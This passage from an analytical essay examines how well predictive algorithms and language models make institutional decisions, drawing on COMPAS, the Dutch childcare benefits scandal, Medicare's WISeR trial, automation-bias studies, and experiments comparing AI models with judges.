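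The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

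The organisers scored the predictions using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with only four pieces of information: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

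The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. This suggests that a more sophisticated method would not have predicted much better from the same data.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this by using the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income at 0.53, but the median gain over a model that used a single piece of information was 0.01.

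Despite these results, institutions may still be able to make some of the predictions they need. Cantrell and colleagues studied predictions six years ahead, while many tools in social services predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. A court predicting whether a defendant will return next month has a better chance of being right than a researcher predicting a nine-year-old's grades at 15. Cantrell and colleagues also left out some of the newest methods.

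To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

*Prediction error = learning error + irreducible error*

Learning error arises when a model misjudges the average outcome for people with the same records. Better methods and more cases can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because people with identical records can have different outcomes. If half the students with identical records will get a grade of 2 and the other half a 4, the best prediction for each student is 3, which will be wrong for all of them however intelligent the system is.

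A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood but began to fail at school after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but scored 1.75, because that term he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. The records used for prediction ended when the children were nine, before these events, so no system, however intelligent, could have found them there.

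Hennessey's case was different. When asked in the survey how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest option, "not very close". In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. An interviewer could have learned this at the time, but a model could not distinguish her from other children who had ticked the same box.

Her case supports the reply in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) that error is "irreducible" only for a given set of data. Researchers may learn to measure things they now miss, and nobody can tell when they have reached the limit. For instance, *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports good predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, although their school careers may not resemble those of children today.

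Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested richer data in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. They had 147 researchers predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used government registers covering about six million people. Others used a survey that had known outcomes for only 1,382 people but included their answers about whether they wanted a child.

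| Best model using | Share of people who had a child that it identified | Share of its predicted births that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Government registers | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

The survey model did better partly because births were more common among the people surveyed. But when the organisers tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better. A language model trained on the registers also scored slightly below a conventional method. Asking people about their plans improved predictions more than using a bigger dataset or a more advanced model.

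Richer data could probably improve these predictions. Sivak and colleagues estimated how accurate predictions could be if chance entered only through conception, pregnancy and failed contraception, and the best models fell well short of that limit. But to get such data, an agency would have to ask people about their private lives. Some would refuse, and others would lie if their answers affected their benefits.

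*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) notes that using more detail to make a prediction more individual can reduce uncertainty in one way and increase it in another. Uncertainty can increase because rare combinations of facts leave few past cases to learn from.

### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 90% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 180 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones.

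| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged claims, or about 15.5%, are fraudulent. Honest claims are so common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the fraudulent claims caught. An overall accuracy figure would not show this. The software classifies 90% of claims correctly, but an agency that approved every claim would be correct in 98% of cases.

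Better software would help if the claims contained the evidence it needed, but even with both rates at 99%, about a third of the flagged people would be honest. The harm depends mostly on what the agency does next. If a flag leads an official to check a payslip, the 980 false alarms are a nuisance, but if it stops the payment, 980 honest households lose their income.

### Choosing the wrong target

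Software can predict only what the records contain, which is often a poor substitute for what the institution cares about. Optum's ImpactPro helped decide which patients should get extra medical care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted health costs. Patients who struggle to get treatment cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, so the software underestimated their needs.

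Even perfect cost predictions would not solve this, because the patients do cost less. A more intelligent system might warn the hospital that cost was the wrong target, as a good analyst would. But the hospital would still have to decide what counts as need and collect data on it.

People also change their behaviour once they know what a score rewards, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In the questionnaire for the bail tool COMPAS, defendants are asked whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up" to send a message. A defendant can easily guess which answer is safer. A skilled interviewer or a more intelligent system might recognise an insincere answer.

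In other cases, the incentive problem remains even if nobody lies. A proposed American scheme for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients who were likely to gain more years of life from a transplant. This would have helped people whose kidneys failed when they were young, and so weakened the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys. Even flawless predictions of survival would have had the same effect. Wang and colleagues say the weaker incentive was one reason the proposal failed.

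### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute about predictive optimisation concerns race. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, gives American courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

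Northpointe replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were roughly right, but ProPublica was comparing error rates, while Northpointe was defending a property close to calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group.

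A tool generally can't have both properties if one group reoffends more often than the other. Take two groups of 100 defendants, with 50 future reoffenders in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose that in each group, the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 18 |
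| Total flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 20 | 12 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Share of them flagged by mistake | 40% | 17% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged as those in group B. In general, if flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of reoffenders, the number of false flags rises in proportion to the number of reoffenders. A group with more reoffenders also has fewer people who will not reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be falsely flagged.

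The court could equalise the 40% and the 17% by using a stricter threshold for group A. Flagged people in group A would then be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in group B, or the tool would miss more of group A's reoffenders. Researchers proved versions of this result in 2016. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

A more intelligent system could reduce the conflict between kinds of fairness by making fewer mistakes of every type, but it could not remove that conflict without perfect foresight. It also could not calculate which kind of fairness matters more, because that is a political choice. A court that buys a risk score may make that choice without noticing.

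Another difficulty is that COMPAS was designed to predict arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference between the groups' reoffending rates reflects policing. The tool's complexity also seems to have added little. As Wang and colleagues report, Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS, which had access to 137 facts about each defendant, did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula using two facts nearly matched it.

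### Challenging a prediction

The remaining objection is that people need to be able to contest a prediction, and a proper way of doing so costs much of the money automation was meant to save. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Neither the officials nor the parents could find out why an application had scored highly.

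If officials found a mistake, even a missing signature, the authority could demand back a whole year's benefits. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model selected people for examination, but officials made the accusations, so Wang and her co-authors overstate its role when they write that it wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Some families came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies rather than through the model. The repayments were harsh because of how the authority read the law, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. A more accurate model would have sent fewer honest parents for examination, but those who had made a small mistake would still have faced ruin.

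American patients have raised similar complaints about nH Predict, which estimates how long a person will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the insurer whose subsidiary runs the tool. They allege that the company used these estimates to end payments too early, overriding the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not determine coverage.

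The lawsuit claims an error rate of 90% because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. But only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the same lawsuit, and they probably have unusually strong cases, so the error rate for everyone else is likely to be lower. The low number of appeals doesn't show that the other decisions were right, though, since a sick person may lack the strength to fight an insurer.

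In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. The insurer had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Suppose a woman is recovering slowly, and nH Predict correctly estimates that patients like her need 17 days of care on average. Some of them will need 30. If the insurer treats the average as a limit, a more intelligent system that calculates the average more precisely won't help her. She needs someone with the authority to extend the payments to consider why her recovery is slow.

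More capable AI could still make appeals easier. A language model can explain a decision in plain words, gather missing documents and help a patient write to the insurer. But its explanation is useful only if it gives the real grounds for the decision, and the institution has to be willing to reverse the decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a system that would avoid these problems. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city developed Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and picked some for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to treat them more fairly than its caseworkers did.

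The city followed much of the advice that critics of such systems give. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect, left out nationality and gender, hired outside experts and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project. The city also tested the model for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the difference largely disappeared in tests.

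In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications and then abandoned it. The model's bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

A more intelligent model might have done better, but the training data would have limited it too, because they came from past investigations and showed little about applicants whom caseworkers had never suspected. The episode also supports testing, since a city that had trusted the laboratory results would have put a biased and nearly useless system into service.

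### Officials predict too

The best defence of predictive optimisation is that institutions can't avoid predicting. A judge who jails a defendant is guessing that he would flee, and a caseworker who opens an investigation is guessing that a claim is false. Neither usually writes down how likely the event is or which facts mattered most. The New York bail study suggested that officials are also less consistent than software.

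Software at least makes predictions that outsiders can check. ProPublica could compare thousands of COMPAS scores from Broward County with later arrests because the scores were on record, while the judges' own predictions were not. If a court drops a risk score for being biased, it goes back to relying on judges' predictions, whose bias is harder to measure.

Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased, but they argue that institutions have other choices. An agency can use a short formula that anyone can calculate by hand, or a public rule based on categories such as age and income. A university with too many good applicants can set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among those who meet it. Institutions can also address some problems without making predictions about individuals, for example by helping every defendant get to court.

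The claim to openness also has limits. Outsiders could check COMPAS's results but not how it calculated them, because the method was proprietary. A defendant can at least ask a judge for reasons.

To settle this for a particular decision, an institution would have to compare whole procedures on similar cases. It could randomly assign applications to officials working as they do now, a simple written rule or the software, with the same limit on how many people each may investigate or refuse. It would then have to track what happened to the applicants, including the worst errors and the appeals, as well as how often the predictions were right. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly argues for judging such systems by the effects of introducing them.

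Agencies can check for missed fraud fairly easily by investigating a random sample of the claims that neither the software nor the officials suspected. Courts have a harder time because they can't observe whether the defendants they detain would have returned to court (the selective-labels problem), and they can't ethically jail defendants at random. But a court could release some low-risk defendants whom its judges would normally detain and see how many return.

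## Whether human review makes narrow automation safe

Institutions usually respond to worries about narrow systems by giving a person the final say. The software does the routine work, and an official supplies the judgement it lacks. If this works, safe automation doesn't require human-level AI, because courts and agencies already employ people who can supply that judgement.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight. He argues that they assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this. Newer studies have more mixed results, which depend a good deal on who the reviewers are and what information they have that the software lacks.

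### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to look at the case, information such as the reasons for a high score, and the authority to change the result. The Dutch childcare benefits officials could not get those reasons, and some Australian aged-care assessors could not override their tool.

Reviewers also need an incentive to disagree with the system. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and the defendant then commits a crime, people will blame the judge for ignoring the score. A judge who jails the defendant can point to the score and is unlikely to be blamed.

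The hardest requirement for reviewers is telling which outputs are wrong. Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 (2%) wrong. A reviewer catches half of these mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions, so the review removes 100 errors and adds 196. It would reduce the total number of errors only if the reviewer overturned less than about 1% of the correct decisions. More accurate software makes this harder because it leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to overturn. Review could still be worthwhile if the mistakes it catches are much more harmful than the ones it adds, as in the earlier calculation about referrals.

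### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A caseworker may overlook an obviously forged payslip because the software did not flag the claim. The caseworker may also stop a payment because the software flagged the claim, even though a payslip in the file explains what triggered the flag. The same risk arises when software drafts a ruling for a judge to sign.

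*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the most worrying figures. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
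|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced of these radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although they could see the image and were free to disagree. The AI product was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real one would mislead a hospital's staff.

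A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but it made the errors larger. The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because the 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right.

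The experts' habit of committing to an estimate first may have helped. Although this means doing the work twice, Green lists it among the more promising ways to improve review, because a person who has already reached a view can compare it with the machine's output.

Whether reviewers correct errors also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. Many offices create this problem by letting staff accept a score with one click but requiring a written justification or a supervisor's approval to override it.

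Such experiments may exaggerate the danger, because the participants often have little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no particular knowledge of tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the researchers found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none.

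*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on a question the researchers considered easy, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Training or a sense of responsibility may explain the cadets' lower rate, but even they did not catch every error.

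Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments of their patients, but could not reliably distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians who had worked without the chatbot. This suggests that the physicians kept thinking for themselves, but the result would look the same if they had ignored the chatbot, and it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

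According to research that Green cites, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches were.

A common proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Reviewers can stop checking a recommendation once they have read a plausible explanation for it.

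### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also err by disagreeing too often. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently reject a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found only a small increase in releases after a 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider risk scores, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Green also cites other studies that found judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

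*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges improved bail decisions in one American court system when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to recent dramatic events.

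So some judges can recognise broken-leg cases. A court could in theory let only those judges overrule the score, but it would struggle to explain to a defendant why his judge was not one of them. A welfare agency could more easily send its difficult cases to the caseworkers with the best records.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases favour the model because someone has already gathered the facts. Even so, the trial shows that adding a human to a more accurate machine does not guarantee a better result.

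### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a large trial in which people and software did work well together. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in an American county met to consider new reports of child abuse and neglect. They had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on past child welfare records, that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

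The trial had a sample of 4,681. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, even though the teams investigated about the same share of families in both. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, rather than simply investigating the children with the highest scores.

The social workers' review differed in several ways from the studies in which review failed. The workers knew things the software did not, including what the caller had just reported. The score summarised family records they would otherwise have had to search for, and their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on recent changes at home. They also considered whether a visit would help, while the software predicted only how much danger a child was in. Because they discussed each family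 as a group, a worker who accepted the score too readily might have to defend that decision to colleagues.

The evidence that the teams did better than the software alone is weaker. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the software decided by itself, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. Differences in harm between racial groups and between other groups also appeared to shrink, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

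The trial is better evidence for decision support than for human review of automated decisions. The county got better decisions without replacing its social workers, who still considered every family themselves and were not asked to approve an answer the software had already given.

### What the law requires

Green sorts the 41 policies into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Most of these policies rely at least partly on the hope that a person will prevent mistakes, though some people also believe that anyone facing a serious decision has a moral claim to a human decision-maker.

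The best-known law in the first group is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

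An organisation can avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

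The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a low score.

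The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office whose staff almost always follow a fraud score, so their signatures might not make the decisions human. But the court did not specify how often an official must depart from a score. A required rate of disagreement would be a poor test, because an official could meet it by overturning correct decisions.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to solve the problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016) by limiting the influence of COMPAS scores. It allowed judges to consider the scores when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this approach, since a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, it has the influence that worried the court.

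Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by setting out what human oversight involves. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in courts and in deciding who gets public benefits. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and reject their outputs, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since studies cited by Green found that the bias persisted even after training and instructions to verify the system. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

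These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, this makes the chance to complain afterwards more important than human involvement beforehand. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations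 about what that phrase covers.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

The United States is testing a rule that lets software approve a request but allows only a person to refuse one. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. The trial applies to 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to assess the requests.

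CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This reserves human time for the decisions that could deny someone treatment. But the companies that conduct the reviews earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse. CMS tries to offset this with audits, unlimited resubmissions at the companies' expense, and no payment for refusals reversed on appeal.

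The digital-rights group EFF sued for records of the trial and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. A low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5% to 10%. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Those figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, or how often a clinician disagreed with the software. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the software.

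Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the trial began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the rest of the listed services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary.

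The effect on injections may be partly temporary. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the gap for injections shrank from roughly 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. For the other services, it fell only from 21% to 18%.

Some patients may have gone without treatment even though nobody refused it. EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection. When his clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form, he did not go. Requiring a clinician to review refusals does not help patients who give up or whose doctors never send the request.

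### The price of careful review

Reviewing decisions thoroughly enough to find exceptional cases takes up much of the staff time that automation saves. Suppose an official needs 30 minutes to decide a case from scratch, so 10,000 cases take 5,000 hours. If software proposes the decisions and officials spend two minutes approving each one, the work takes about 333 hours. But officials are unlikely to discover in two minutes that a bridge was closed or that a defendant wrote a threatening message. If they spend 25 minutes reading each file properly, the work takes nearly 4,200 hours, and the agency saves only a sixth of its staff time.

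An institution could instead review only refusals and other harmful results, as WISeR does. If the software refuses 10% of the 10,000 cases, reviewing those carefully takes about 417 hours. This suits a benefits office, where a wrong refusal can leave a family without food and a wrong approval usually costs only money. It is less suitable for prescription renewals or bail, where the worst mistake may be approving a dangerous drug or releasing a dangerous person.

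Another reply is that reviewers could check a random sample. Suppose a faulty rule affects 10% of the cases. A sample of 500 would contain about 50 of them, enough for any competent reviewer to notice the rule. But if 20 of the 10,000 cases contain unrelated grave mistakes, the same sample will contain only about one of them, and the review won't help the other 19 people.

Audits can test the reviewers as well as the software. An agency could slip cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch, or have a second official decide some cases without seeing the software's answer. These tests would cost far less than careful review of every case, though they would still miss rare mistakes. Green would go further and require agencies to show that their proposed form of review works before they adopt a system. Agencies would have to publish the evidence, and the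 public would have to review and approve their justification for the system before they could use it.

The remaining reply is to make appeals easy, so that affected people, like the claimant behind the closed bridge, can point out the exceptional cases themselves. But Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. An agency can reduce that burden by continuing payments until it has decided the appeal and by letting people speak to an official who can change the result. It can also look for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds, which would have ended Robodebt much sooner.

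Appeals catch errors only when the person who receives the decision has a reason to complain. A defendant whom the software wrongly releases will not appeal, nor will a patient who is glad to have her pills and does not know they have become dangerous. Unless the software can recognise such cases and refer them to a person, someone has to review every file carefully, and automation saves very little.

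## How general-purpose models decide legal cases

A language model can read an entire case file in seconds, so it might pick up the threatening message or the closed bridge that a narrow system ignores and a hurried reviewer misses. Trying language models on legal cases also directly tests the second premise, that judgement needs general intelligence. Language models can answer questions on most subjects, but the 2024 and 2025 models in the experiments below fell well short of skilled people at many tasks. If one of them could decide hard cases as well as a judge, judgement would require broad knowledge but not human-level AI.

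### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was adapted from a real prosecution at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The model received the facts, each side's arguments, summaries of the law and earlier rulings, and the trial court's decision, which it had to uphold or overturn.

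The versions of the file differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the trial court had followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal point. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, so someone who strictly applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

GPT-4o did that, and so did law students who had taken part in the same experiment. The portrayal of the defendant did influence the judges, and they followed precedent less closely than the model did. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, with only about eight per version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

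Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote for the two researchers, who lightly edited it, attributes this to the tested model's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot establish that.

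According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested a simpler explanation in an April 2026 lecture. Language models learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges present their rulings as following from the rules, whatever their real reasons. A model trained on this "official story" would learn to decide cases the way judges say they do.

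### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used newer models and a more ordinary question. In an earlier experiment, 61 federal judges had decided which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. According to passages of the paper quoted on the discussion forum Hacker News, participants imagined they were judges in Wyoming or South Dakota and chose between the law of Kansas and the law of Nebraska. The accident had happened in either Kansas or Nebraska.

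Wyoming's fixed rule for such cases is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Comparing the two shows whether people depart from the expected answer more often when the law gives them discretion.

The Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua's *GPT-5 одержал победу над судьями-людьми в юридическом противостоянии* gives these results:

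| Decision-maker | Share of answers that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Because there were only two possible answers, random guessing would score about 50%. Always choosing Nebraska law would score about the same if Nebraska was the right answer about half the time. The judges' score could therefore reflect confusion, or a preference unrelated to where the accident happened. With 61 judges, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%, which is still far below the best models' scores.

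The paper counts any departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a loose standard may be using discretion the standard allows. The judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the difference could be due to chance. They also made some plain mistakes about the facts or the law, which discretion cannot explain.

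Commenters on Hacker News raised two reasonable doubts about the comparison. The original experiment may have been in GPT-5's training data, in which case the model could have learned the expected answers. Federal judges also tend to leave such technical questions to their clerks, so the experiment may have compared the model with people who were out of practice. Asking one model the same question many times also does not produce many independent judges. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it was reliable on this problem, but it might give the same wrong answer every time on another.

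### Whether strictness is a virtue

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the models are better judges. They argue, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally or socially bad result. They also argue that if professional judges are better than law students, and GPT-4o decides like a student, then GPT-4o is probably worse than the professionals.

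The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial, assessing a witness or recognizing a bad argument, and the experiment measured none of these skills. Their response to a sympathetic defendant could be a fault that experience does not remove. It could also be unfair, because a good lawyer helps make a defendant seem sympathetic, and some defendants cannot afford one.

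Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, told Rapoport, a law professor, that she follows the law even when it and the evidence compel a result she dislikes. But she may add a footnote explaining why she dislikes it, urge the higher court to reconsider its precedent, or warn the lawyers early that they would do better to settle. These options let her apply a rule strictly and still respond to its consequences, whereas GPT-4o could only uphold the decision or overturn it.

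We learn little from either experiment about judgement in the second premise's sense, which is deciding a case that no rule settles in advance. Wyoming's rule settled the accident case once the accident's location was known. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy was legally irrelevant, so ignoring it was not a legal error, and a model that did so might still weigh hardship sensibly where the law requires it. A better test would use a law that makes hardship relevant, such as the "special circumstances" clause Pintarich relied on when he asked the Australian tax office to cancel his interest.

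Another useful test would be a case like Fuller's war memorial, where reading the rule literally defeats its purpose. Posner and Saran's models might still pass, because a model can follow precedent without reading rules literally.

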